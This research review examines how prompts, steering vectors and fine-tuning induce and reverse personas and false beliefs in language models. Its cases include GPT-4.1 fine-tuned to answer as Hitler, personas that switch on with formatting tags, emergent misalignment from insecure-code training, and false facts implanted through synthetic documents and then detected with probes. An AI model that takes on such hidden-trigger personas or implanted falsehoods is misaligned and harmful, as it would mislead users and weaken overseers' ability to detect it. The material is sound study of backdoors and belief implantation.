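Steering distinguishes the model with the higher barrier from the one that only learns less from examples. It does not distinguish a higher barrier from a weaker response to both examples and steering, because the thresholds depend only on the ratios of b to γ and b to a, which stay the same if all three numbers halve. Narcissism in Llama may be such a case, if Bigelow and colleagues are right about the weak signal. The experimenter can still tell the two models apart by their starting probabilities, but only if they can read small probabilities directly from the model.

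The second scale could also help with censored results. Suppose a model has b = −12, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Reversing its disposition would take 225 examples, so a test that stops at 128 would not record a reversal. Steering that adds 6 to b would lower the threshold to about 56, from which the experimenter could estimate the original barrier. This depends on the effects of steering and examples being additive, including for dispositions that are harder to reverse than the ones Bigelow and colleagues tested.

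There is some reason to doubt that the effects of prompting and steering always add in log odds. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model had to pick the five statements out of ten that best fit its persona. Steering toward or away from extraversion changed its choices, but once the prompt described an extroverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. The description may have overridden steering, which would contradict the formula's assumption that they add. Or it may have shifted the log odds too far for steering to visibly change the choices. If the description put them at +10 and steering lowered them by 4, the model would still choose the extroverted statements more than 99% of the time. The choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that used a weaker description and recorded the probabilities could.

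Steering strengths also can't be compared directly between models, because the vectors differ in length and so do the activations they are added to. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. A vector of length 5 is a large disturbance where activations have a typical length of 10, but a modest one where the typical length is 50. This puts the size of the disturbance on a common scale, but two equal disturbances may still have different effects on the log odds.

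The vector's effect also depends on how the experimenter computes it. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors computed from a single question, even after scaling both to the same length. They have no explanation for this. A weaker vector has a lower a, so the same barrier would appear larger on the steering scale.

Strong steering can damage the model. In the main experiments with Llama, the effect of steering was predictable up to a strength of about 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and up to about 1.5 for the two nihilistic traits. At much higher strengths, the answer probabilities drifted toward 50%, even in prompts with many examples. Because the threshold is also defined as a 50% probability, a damaged model that is guessing between Yes and No could be mistaken for one that has just reached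 it. To rule this out, the experimenter has to check that the probability keeps rising above 50% when the steering gets slightly stronger.

Steering may do less obvious damage at lower strengths. Raj used the same steering method on seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing strengths meant to lower accuracy on three tests of general ability by no more than a fixed amount. When the limit was one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. A barrier that takes a lot of steering to overcome may therefore be hard to measure without also changing what the model can do.

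*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the S-shaped response to steering. It proves that, in a simplified language model, the total probability of words belonging to the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words instead rises to a peak and then falls as a few other words take up most of the probability, and the position of the peak depends on the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models showed the predicted patterns. An experimenter who tracks one word that expresses a trait might therefore see its probability fall while the trait is still getting stronger. Yes-or-no questions avoid some of this difficulty because there are only two words to compare.

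The second scale isn't available in some models. Bigelow and colleagues report that steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They suggest that the model may represent the persona in a more complicated way than as a single direction, that it may not represent the persona at all, or that their method may have failed to find the right vector.

### How the internal states move as examples accumulate

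Bigelow and colleagues inferred the model's position between two personas from its answers. Yan, Yang and Zhong looked for shifts between personas in the activations (*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, 2026). They used the Anthropic statements for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. For each persona, they gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of 128 statements and averaged the resulting activations to get a reference vector. They then gave the model between 0 and 128 new statements from one persona and found the mixture of the three reference vectors closest to its activations.

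For psychopathy, the weight on the correct vector rose steadily:

| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The other two personas gave similar results, as did Qwen 2.5 7B. The starting weight is always one third because the three prompts are identical when they contain no statements. It doesn't show that the model is initially as disposed toward psychopathy as toward agreeableness, so these weights can't replace b as a measure of the barrier.

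Yan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with yes-or-no questions and five personas. As the number of examples grew, the weight on the correct persona correlated with the log odds of the matching answer, at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. This suggests that the log odds in the formula correspond to something inside the network, but it isn't strong evidence on its own, since any two quantities that rise with the number of examples will be correlated. Yan and colleagues didn't alter the persona weights to see whether the answers changed, and they describe their evidence from ordinary language models as observational.

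One of their results fits a Bayesian reading less well. They gave Llama 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with interest in science, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the statements. If each statement is reasonably informative, a learner inferring which single persona is speaking should become nearly certain of whichever has a clear majority. The activations look more like an average of the statements. An average could still produce the S-shaped curves in the answers if later layers convert it into a choice between Yes and No.

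Their work also narrows the possible explanations for the failure with Phi-4-mini. On simple word tasks such as translation and finding antonyms, its activations separated the tasks about as clearly as those of most of the other eleven models they compared. Phi-4-mini can evidently represent some tasks as directions, so the failure may come from the personas or from how Bigelow and colleagues built the steering vectors.

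### Behaviors with more than two outcomes

The formula describes how a model shifts between a persona and its absence, but many dispositions have more than one alternative. A model that stops refusing might comply fully, give a vague answer or change the subject. Each has its own probability, and there may be no single threshold at which full compliance replaces refusal. The sentiment test had three labels, but the experimenters reduced the outcome to whether the model followed the switched labeling.

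A follow-up by some of the same researchers deals with several concepts at once. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate them after every sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and some sentences changed them far more than others. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, so the ratings could not be steered independently.

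Free text therefore lacks the regularity that the threshold formula depends on. Demonstrations of psychopathic answers are similar enough to be treated as equal amounts of evidence, at least on average, and they all shift the model's answers in the same direction. A sentence in a story or an argument may add a lot of evidence, add none, or undo the effect of earlier sentences, so the number of sentences has no fixed relation to the shift in log odds.

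## Reversing a fine-tuned persona after one to five passes of training

Bigelow and colleagues measured how far chat models were from adopting a persona, but they couldn't know how much training had created that distance. Arora and colleagues controlled the training, but only in small models of an artificial language. Berczi, Kim and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning of a large commercial model, training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler. They then tested how well ordinary assistant answers in the prompt could undo this after different amounts of training. They posted their early results, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. The work came from MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors.

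### The persona and the tests

The training data were 90 short questions with answers that match Hitler's biography but don't name him. One answer gives the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border. Each fact is harmless and would fit many people, but together they fit only one famous person. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on these facts can adopt the whole persona, even when answering unrelated questions. They called this "weird generalization".

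GPT-4.1 had trained on 180 question-answer pairs after epoch 2 and 450 after epoch 5, with the same 90 pairs repeated in each epoch.

The counter-evidence consisted of similar personal questions with the answers an assistant would normally give. In one example, a user asks "Do you wear glasses?" and the assistant replies that it is an AI and has no physical form.

Berczi and colleagues measured identity by asking the model for its name, birthplace, mother's name, father's name and year of birth. They measured alignment with five open questions unrelated to biography, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thinks about gender roles. They asked each question 20 times, in separate conversations, giving 100 answers per measure at each context dose. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the alignment answers from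 0 to 100.

### How much the assistant answers recovered

After epoch 2, the model identified as Hitler in 71% of answers when the prompt contained no counter-evidence. Adding assistant answers to the prompt recovered 68% of the alignment score that the model had lost. After epoch 5, the model identified as Hitler in 99% of answers without counter-evidence, and adding assistant answers recovered only 14% of the lost score.

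If the original model scored 90 for alignment and the fine-tuned one scored 50, a 68% recovery would bring the score back up to about 77, and a 14% recovery would bring it to about 56. These scores are invented, because Berczi and colleagues give the percentages without the scores behind them. If the model had lost more alignment by epoch 5 than by epoch 2, the same gain in points would count as a smaller recovery. The size of the loss also depends on the questions. When Berczi and colleagues induced the persona in Llama 3.3 70B with facts in the prompt, the score fell from about 92 to 53 on their five questions, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

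The persona reversed less after more training, as expected if reversal measures training. But ordinary questions already distinguish a model with 71% identity from one with 99%. A stricter test would compare two epochs with identity equally close to 100% to see whether the later one is harder to reverse. The post reports recovery for only two of the five epochs, so it doesn't answer this question.

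Measuring recovery at a limited dose of context also doesn't establish the threshold, which is the dose needed to reverse the persona. After epoch 5, the persona was probably still dominant when the test ended, so its threshold is probably above the largest dose tested. Even this lower limit is unclear, because Berczi and colleagues don't state how many assistant answers produced each recovery.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts the model's prior toward the persona, and that after enough training the prior is so concentrated that context no longer shifts it. In one version of the post, they wrote that later checkpoints "crystallise". A rough calculation in log odds shows that a less drastic change could produce the same figures. The calculation assumes that counter-evidence reduced identity by the same fraction as it reduced the alignment loss.

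| | After epoch 2 | After epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona identity without counter-evidence | 71% | 99% |
| Starting log odds of not answering as Hitler | −0.9 | −4.6 |
| Alignment loss recovered | 68% | 14% |
| Persona identity with counter-evidence (assumed) | 23% | 85% |
| Log odds with counter-evidence | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Shift in log odds | 2.1 | 2.9 |

On this assumption, the assistant answers shifted the log odds at least as much after epoch 5 as after epoch 2. Recovery was lower after epoch 5 because the log odds started much further from zero.

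The calculation is too imprecise to show that the counter-evidence became more effective. If 99 of 100 answers matched Hitler, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99.8%, so the shift after epoch 5 could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.5. Identity and alignment also may not recover in proportion to each other. The published numbers are therefore compatible with the in-context learning rate falling, rising or staying the same between the two epochs.

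If a given number of assistant answers shifted the log odds by the same amount after epoch 2 and epoch 5, the two thresholds would differ only because of the starting log odds. The model would then need about five times as many answers after epoch 5 under the straight-line formula, or about 26 times as many if the total shift grows with the square root of the number of answers. A persona that reverses at ten answers after epoch 2 would reverse at about 50 or 260 after epoch 5, and a short test would record a failure in either case.

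To estimate the thresholds, an experimenter would need to measure identity at many doses for every epoch, until it fell below 50% or the curve clearly flattened. Reading probabilities near 99% directly from the model would help. The experimenter would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce quite different models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a version of the Hitler data, adding a system prompt meant to keep the persona from spreading. Under one test prompt, some copies never identified as Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Berczi and colleagues mention no repeated runs. Comparing epochs within one run would still show that extra training made that copy harder to reverse, but another copy might recover very differently at the same epoch.

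### Why a few assistant answers strengthened the persona

After epochs 1 and 2, putting four or eight assistant answers in the prompt made the model identify as Hitler more often than it did with none, the opposite of the intended effect. The rate fell only with more answers.

Berczi and colleagues think the format causes the increase in identity. Like the fine-tuning data, the counter-evidence is a series of short personal questions and answers. A few such exchanges may make the prompt look like the training data and bring out the persona, until the content of the answers outweighs the resemblance. The lack of a reported increase after epoch 5 doesn't count against this explanation, because identity was already at 99% and had almost no room to rise.

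Other experiments make the explanation plausible. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary open questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, as if filling in a code template. The instruction was harmless but resembled the prompts on which the model had learned to write flawed code.

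The counter-evidence also resembles the training data in topic, not just format. A question about glasses is one that someone might ask about a historical figure, so the topic could have triggered the persona too. An experimenter could test the two separately by putting neutral questions in the same short format, and by presenting the assistant's denials in a different format, such as one long paragraph.

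An early rise complicates the threshold, whatever its cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts at 71% identity and each assistant answer lowers the log odds of the persona by 0.15, but the familiar format raises them by 1.5 as soon as there are any examples. This gives a curve of the same general shape.

| Assistant answers | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, familiar format | 71% | 86% | 77% | 50% | 8% |
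| Identity, unfamiliar format | 71% | 57% | 43% | 18% | 2% |

The threshold is 16 answers in the familiar format and 6 in the unfamiliar one, even though the same fine-tuning produced the persona and each answer carries the same evidence against it. An experimenter who tried only 4 and 8 answers in the familiar format would conclude that counter-evidence strengthens the persona. If a persona started slightly below 50%, the curve could cross 50% once while rising and again while falling, so the experimenter would have to specify which crossing counts.

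### A persona that depends on a tag

Berczi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 whose persona depends on formatting. The 90 facts had opening and closing tags, and the rest of the data were untagged, ordinary answers that the model itself had produced. The original dataset has 3,000 of these ordinary examples, according to Dubiński and colleagues. A model trained this way normally acts as an assistant and takes on the persona when asked to use the tags.

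This model identified as Hitler 60% of the time on tagged questions. Assistant answers with the same tags cut this to 0%, while untagged ones raised it to 72%.

The two kinds of counter-evidence differ only in their formatting, yet one removed the persona and the other left it at least as strong. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate odds for the persona with and without the tag, and that evidence in one setting doesn't update the odds in the other. This explains why untagged answers failed to weaken the persona, but not why identity rose above 60%. They argue that untagged assistant answers make the persona relatively more likely when the tag is present. The format effect from the other experiment could also have contributed, since these answers were also short replies to personal questions.

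The increase may also be partly due to chance. With 100 answers in each condition, a difference of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points. The fall from 60% to 0% is far too large to be due to chance.

The tagged model therefore has no single persona strength. On an ordinary question, there is little or no persona to reverse. On a tagged question, tagged counter-evidence reverses the persona completely, but untagged counter-evidence does not. Someone who used only ordinary assistant answers as counter-evidence might wrongly conclude that the persona was trained too deeply for context to reverse. Anyone reporting a threshold for such a model therefore has to describe both the test question and the counter-evidence.

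A prompt alone can also produce this kind of separation. Berczi and colleagues filled a prompt with equal numbers of tagged facts about Hitler and untagged assistant answers. The model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time on tagged questions and stayed closer to the assistant on untagged ones. When they moved the tags to the assistant answers, the pattern reversed, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the tags rather than to something in the questions.

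The system prompt also affects how often the persona appears. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with the same kind of tagged persona by asking for their name 1,000 times. Without a system prompt, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The sentence "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised this to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered it to zero. Neither sentence mentions Hitler or gives evidence about who is speaking, so the number of assistant answers needed to reverse the persona under one system prompt may be a poor guide to the number needed under another.

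### How many facts induce a persona without fine-tuning

Berczi and colleagues also ran the opposite measurement. They counted how many of the biographical facts they had to put in the prompt before models without the fine-tuning answered as Hitler. This measures the strength of the ordinary assistant persona, with the facts as counter-evidence.

Llama 3.3 70B reached 50% identity at about six facts and nearly 100% by fifteen. Qwen3 Next 80B needed more facts, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. GPT-4.1 followed a curve similar to Llama's but leveled off at around 90%.

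The results, including which model is more resistant, also depend on the character the facts describe. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama, but it gave evil responses 44% of the time after a single example portraying the killer robot from the first *Terminator* film, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. Facts about US presidents produced president-like answers 40% to 60% of the time at 32 examples. Three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, had essentially no effect even at 90 examples, though fine-tuning on them does change a model's persona. Berczi and colleagues suspect that examples in a prompt can only bring out a character that was already well represented in pretraining.

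*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied the method to 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B, ten of them real people and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Identity averaged 0.3% at four facts, 25% at ten and 50% at 32. These averages combine the more famous figures, who reached 80% to 100%, with the more obscure ones, who stayed at zero.

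A fuller paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extends the induction experiments to nine personas and thirteen models. Models identified as the persona more than half the time after three to ten facts about it. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment even when models adopted them fully, but models with harmful personas expressed those personas' characteristic views on up to 80% of unrelated questions. The paper's abstract covers only inducing personas, and the recovery figures for fine-tuned personas come from the forum post.

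### Whether context and fine-tuning act on the same thing

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and examples both shift the same log odds, so their effects add up. If so, an experimenter could express an amount of fine-tuning as an equivalent number of examples. They had not tested the proposal when they wrote the post, but their next steps included an experiment that varies both amounts together.

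One reason for doubt is that models often treat a persona in the prompt as a role. When a reader of the post tried a version of the induction experiment, Llama sometimes described the person in the examples, or remarked that the user seemed to be building a profile, instead of answering as that person. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that personas induced by examples are largely role-play. Their early experiments suggested that fine-tuned personas go beyond role-play. If so, assistant answers in the prompt might reverse a fine-tuned persona by getting the model to play an assistant, and the reversal would be weak evidence of how firmly the model holds the persona.

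*Personascope*, a June 2026 follow-up by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, measured the depth of a persona with a score from 0 to 1 instead of counting examples. The score combines how often the model claims to be the character with how well the claim survives pressure, such as a request to step out of any role and say what it really is. The paper also scored how far the persona changed the model's behavior on questions about harm and values. The results below are for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books.

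| How they induced the persona | Persona depth | Change in values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a tag, tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning produced a deeper persona than examples did, and the tagged version was shallower than the untagged one even with its tag present. But a short system prompt, with no training, scored highest on both measures. This persona's resistance to pressure therefore doesn't show how much training produced it. The ranking held with a second model as the judge, though the researchers didn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs. The phrasing of the questions also had a large effect. In one test of whether the tagged model stayed in character, it scored 0.80 on a leading question and zero on an open one.

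Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a persona changes what a model treats as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each historical figure, after which it identified itself as the figure 98% of the time. They then had it state a false claim the figure would have believed and told it that many experts disagree. It stood by the claim only 14% of the time, often retracting it while still speaking in character. Its internal activations also continued to represent such claims much as before. Counting the assistant answers needed to change the name the model gives would not measure this difference between the identity it claims and the beliefs it defends.

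## Arguing a model out of a false fact it was trained on

Sturgeon and colleagues' historical personas usually retracted a false claim once they were told in the prompt that experts disagreed. But those models had learned from fine-tuning to speak as a particular person, not that the claim was true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on false facts, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (350°F is usual), and then tried to get the models to abandon those facts.

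They measure "belief depth", which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model sticks to the fact when challenged or told to check its own thinking. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the false claim resemble its activations for true statements. Only robustness tests reversal by context, but the other two parts help interpret the results.

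### Three ways to implant a fact

The experiments used 24 false facts in four classes, ordered by how hard they should be to implant. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its pretraining data end.

| Class | Facts | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
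| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league | News reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. They implanted the fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways.

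The simplest method was a system prompt. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

Another method, AlphaEdit, edits the weights directly. It finds the layer that holds an existing association, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F, and changes the weights there so that baking a cake leads to 450°F instead. Each edit handles one short association, so the researchers had to break the description into many single-sentence claims.

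The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They averaged about 500 tokens, or about 20 million in total. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Including the web pages kept Llama from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

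Another Claude model scored each answer by reading descriptions of the true and false worlds and judging which one the answer fit. The belief rate is the share of answers it judged to fit the false world.

In ordinary use, the system prompt and document training worked about equally well. Models given either one applied the false baking temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven and when they estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Only the egregious facts often failed to carry over to practical tasks. The edited models mostly didn't use the implanted facts. These tasks alone would have given little reason to think that document training had instilled the facts more firmly than a prompt.

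### Three challenges

The differences appeared when the researchers challenged the model in three ways. In the first, they told it in a system prompt, "You were just finetuned on something false," and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they showed it a passage that agreed with the false fact, asked what was false in the passage, and then repeated the original question. In the third, another model debated it for four turns, pointing out contradictions and arguing that the fact was false.

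Slocum and colleagues plot the results for each method and class without printing the percentages, but the pattern is clear.

| Test | System prompt | Direct edit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Uses the fact | Mostly doesn't use it | Uses the fact |
| Instruction to distrust training | Large drop in belief | Fails | Slight drop |
| Request to find errors | Large drop | Fails | Misses the falsehood, except in the least plausible facts |
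| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the fact | Fails | Keeps the fact, except for some egregious ones |

All the document-trained models were trained on the same number of documents, but their egregious beliefs were fragile and most of the others were not. Robustness therefore depends on how strongly earlier knowledge opposes the new fact, as well as on the amount of training.

One published debate concerns a 2022 referendum in Kansas, where 59% of voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the implanted version, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. The opponent argued that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law so quickly. The document-trained model answered with details about rural turnout and kept treating the amendment as passed. The prompted model also defended the result at first. In its third answer it apologized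 but repeated that the amendment had passed, and in its fourth it admitted that its account was "problematic" but never said that the amendment had failed.

That last answer is hard to score simply, and the scoring rule makes this worse by discarding ambiguous answers. Suppose that before a challenge, 90 of 100 answers fit the false world, 5 fit the true one and 5 are ambiguous. Afterward, the counts are 45, 5 and 50. The reported belief rate falls only from 95% to 90%, even though half as many answers clearly endorse the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) adapted several of these tests in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* and avoided this problem by dividing by the total number of questions.

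The opponent in the Kansas debate also never stated the real result. It argued only that the story was implausible, so the model keeping its belief through the debate doesn't show that it would have resisted an accurate news report.

### Stronger evidence

Each of the three challenges has one fixed strength, so it can only sort beliefs into those that survive and those that don't. The invented numbers in the table below show how much this can hide. They give the probability that a model still endorses a false fact after challenges that lower the log odds of endorsing it by 3, 6 or 10.

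| Log odds of endorsing the fact at first | No challenge | Lowered by 3 | Lowered by 6 | Lowered by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% | 27% |

The weakest challenge makes the beliefs that start at 5 and 9 look similarly robust, and the strongest challenge reverses all three beliefs. An experimenter therefore needs challenges of several strengths to rank the beliefs by robustness.

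The appendix to *Believe It or Not* includes a few graded tests. In one, the researchers told the model progressively more about its situation: that it should scrutinize what it knows, that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and that fine-tuning had taught it something false. More information lowered belief slightly in the document-trained models and substantially in the prompted ones. In another, they surrounded the question with 2, 3, 5 or 10 distracting clauses. The clauses had no effect on the document-trained models, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't undo the belief.

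The most revealing graded test gave the model the whole description of the true world and varied where it came from. The description had the least effect in a system prompt. It had more effect when a user presented it, especially with greater confidence and authority, and the most when it appeared as the result of a web search that the model seemed to have made. Whatever its source, the description changed the answers much more than the distrust instruction or the four-turn debate did.

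Slocum and colleagues also ran the search test in reverse, giving the original Llama, which had no implanted beliefs, a search result that supported the false fact. For most classes, it accepted the false fact about as readily as the document-trained models returned to the true one. They conclude that the models are very sensitive to authoritative text in general.

Few reversal experiments include a comparison like this, in which the same kind of evidence also works against a belief from pretraining. The result could mean that the implanted beliefs were about as strong as the pretrained ones. It could also mean that a search result is strong enough evidence to reverse weak and strong beliefs alike, as in the last column of the table. Testing a series of weaker search results, perhaps shorter or less certain ones, could distinguish these possibilities.

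Text that supports a belief can also weaken it. When the researchers gave document-trained models a system prompt supporting the implanted fact, belief rose marginally for subtle facts and those from before the cutoff but fell significantly for egregious ones. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, context simply adds to the log odds, so supporting text should never weaken a belief. Perhaps stressing an absurd claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to examine it.

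### Reasoning effort as a dose

Slocum and colleagues came closest to measuring a dose-response curve when they used four ways to vary how long a model reasoned before answering. They trained Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning first, on six of the false facts: two egregious, two subtle and two from before the cutoff. In every condition, they told the model to think critically about the question, the reliability of its knowledge and possible contradictions.

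| What they varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Number of thinking steps requested | 0, 2, 10 or 30 |
| Depth of analysis requested | Increasingly long and rigorous reasoning from first principles |
| Time the model should imagine spending | 5 seconds to a full working day |
| Number of reasoning tokens | An exact budget, enforced by cutting off long reasoning or preventing the model from stopping early |

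The added context here was the model's own reasoning, and more of it barely changed the model's belief in the implanted facts. None of the four methods consistently lowered that belief. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that point.

There was some sign that the flat average hid changes that cancelled out. When the model switched positions partway through its reasoning, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious false facts and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones. But it switched in 10% of cases or fewer, and the curves for each class of fact were also flat.

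The result is censored, but the curve was flat, so nothing in the data suggests a threshold at 2,000 or 5,000 tokens. In the straight-line formula, the in-context learning rate was close to zero.

Reasoning tokens also differ from demonstrations and arguments because the experimenter doesn't choose their content. A model that has learned the false fact will probably write reasoning that supports it, so a long chain of thought may contain no more counter-evidence than a short one. In one example, Qwen wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still concluded 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens. Only the token budget directly controls the amount of reasoning, since the other three methods change an instruction and the length of the model's response to it can vary.

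Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little reason to question their deeply held beliefs. If so, the flat curve may reflect how Qwen reasons more than how firmly it holds these facts. Repeating the test with a false fact that comes only from a system prompt could help check this. If more reasoning overturned that fact but not the trained one, the flat curve would be better evidence of a strong belief. Models that can reason productively for longer might also give a different curve.

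### One belief, different scores

The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. When the researchers showed it a text that stated the same law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false. A belief score would therefore be high if it were based on the physics problems and low if it were based on the model's critique of the text.

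Similar differences appeared across the egregious facts. The document-trained models often endorsed these facts when answering open questions, but endorsed them much less often when given full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. For these facts, the form of the question changes the apparent strength of the belief, even though the weights are the same.

Asking a model to find errors also hints that the text contains at least one, which can make the model look for mistakes in something it accepts. In the Kansas case, the document-trained model produced a confused objection to a detail about the abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. To separate real doubt from compliance with the request, an experimenter could measure how often the original model rejects true statements when asked to find errors in them.

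The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have belief-like behavioral tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, which makes measurement the main difficulty. The gravity model fits that description. Its knowledge of the real law evidently survived the fine-tuning, and some prompts brought it out. Averaging its scores on the physics problems and the criticism test would give a middling score, as if the model were unsure about gravity, when it was consistent within each kind of task. Reporting the scores separately is more informative.

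*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that models trained on synthetic documents might only be playing along with the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an untrained model to pretend that the false facts were true. It answered open questions much as the document-trained models did, but its belief rate fell sharply when it was told to scrutinize its reasoning. It also gave up subtle facts and those from before the cutoff much more often when a false answer could cause real harm. For those facts at least, document training had an effect beyond that of an instruction to pretend.

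### Whether probes agree with the answers

Probes are a way to look for disbelief that a model's answers don't reveal. A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates two groups of activations, here those for true and false statements. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 statements about ordinary topics, then applied it to the true and false versions of each implanted fact. They counted an implant as successful when the probe labeled the false version true and the true version false.

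By this measure, the system prompt and the documents both worked for most facts except the egregious ones. The probe therefore classified prompted facts as true even though the model abandoned them under pressure. This mismatch shrank when the researchers applied the probe with the distrust instruction in the prompt. The instruction lowered the probe's belief rate more for prompted models than for document-trained ones, as it had with their answers. It seems that a probe measures how the model represents a claim in the current context, and that its reading without pressure doesn't predict how the model will respond to pressure.

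The researchers also designed a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Including implanted true facts makes it harder for the probe to succeed merely by recognizing that a fact came from synthetic documents.

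This probe detected most of the false facts. It missed only document-trained facts in the most plausible classes, including all of those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Models generally held to the subtle facts under the behavioral challenges, but the probe still detected those facts. The behavioral and probe results therefore agree for the most and least plausible facts and disagree for those in between, although the comparison is inexact because the model sizes differed.

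The probe's ability to detect implanted facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The probe relied partly on a feature related to how normal or unsurprising something is. The synthetic documents often describe their facts as surprising, so the probe may have detected the style of the documents as well as the falsity of the facts. Another feature responded to hypothetical scenarios. This is more suggestive of disbelief, since a model might store an implanted fact as something like a hypothetical.

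Sutradhar and Roger used another method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they point toward. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced while Qwen3-8B generated text based on a false fact. These words surfaced much more than usual when the fact appeared only in the system prompt, but not when the model had learned it from documents. The result for prompted facts contradicts that of the standard probe in *Believe It or Not*, perhaps because Sutradhar and Roger prompted the model with a single sentence, while Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts, or because the models and methods differ.

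They also fine-tuned a model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. After training on 10,000 facts, the model accepted new tagged facts, without citing the prompt as their source, on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. The lens then showed little sign that the model represented these new facts as false. When users disagreed, however, the model abandoned them more often than models trained on documents about each fact did. Here too, a model can accept a fact internally without holding to it when challenged. Training can also greatly increase the effect of one sentence of context, even when the training never mentioned the fact in that sentence.

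### The amount and variety of training

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how many it takes to instill a belief. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, it was already high for subtle facts and those from before the cutoff, at least on direct questions, while belief in egregious facts kept rising with more documents.

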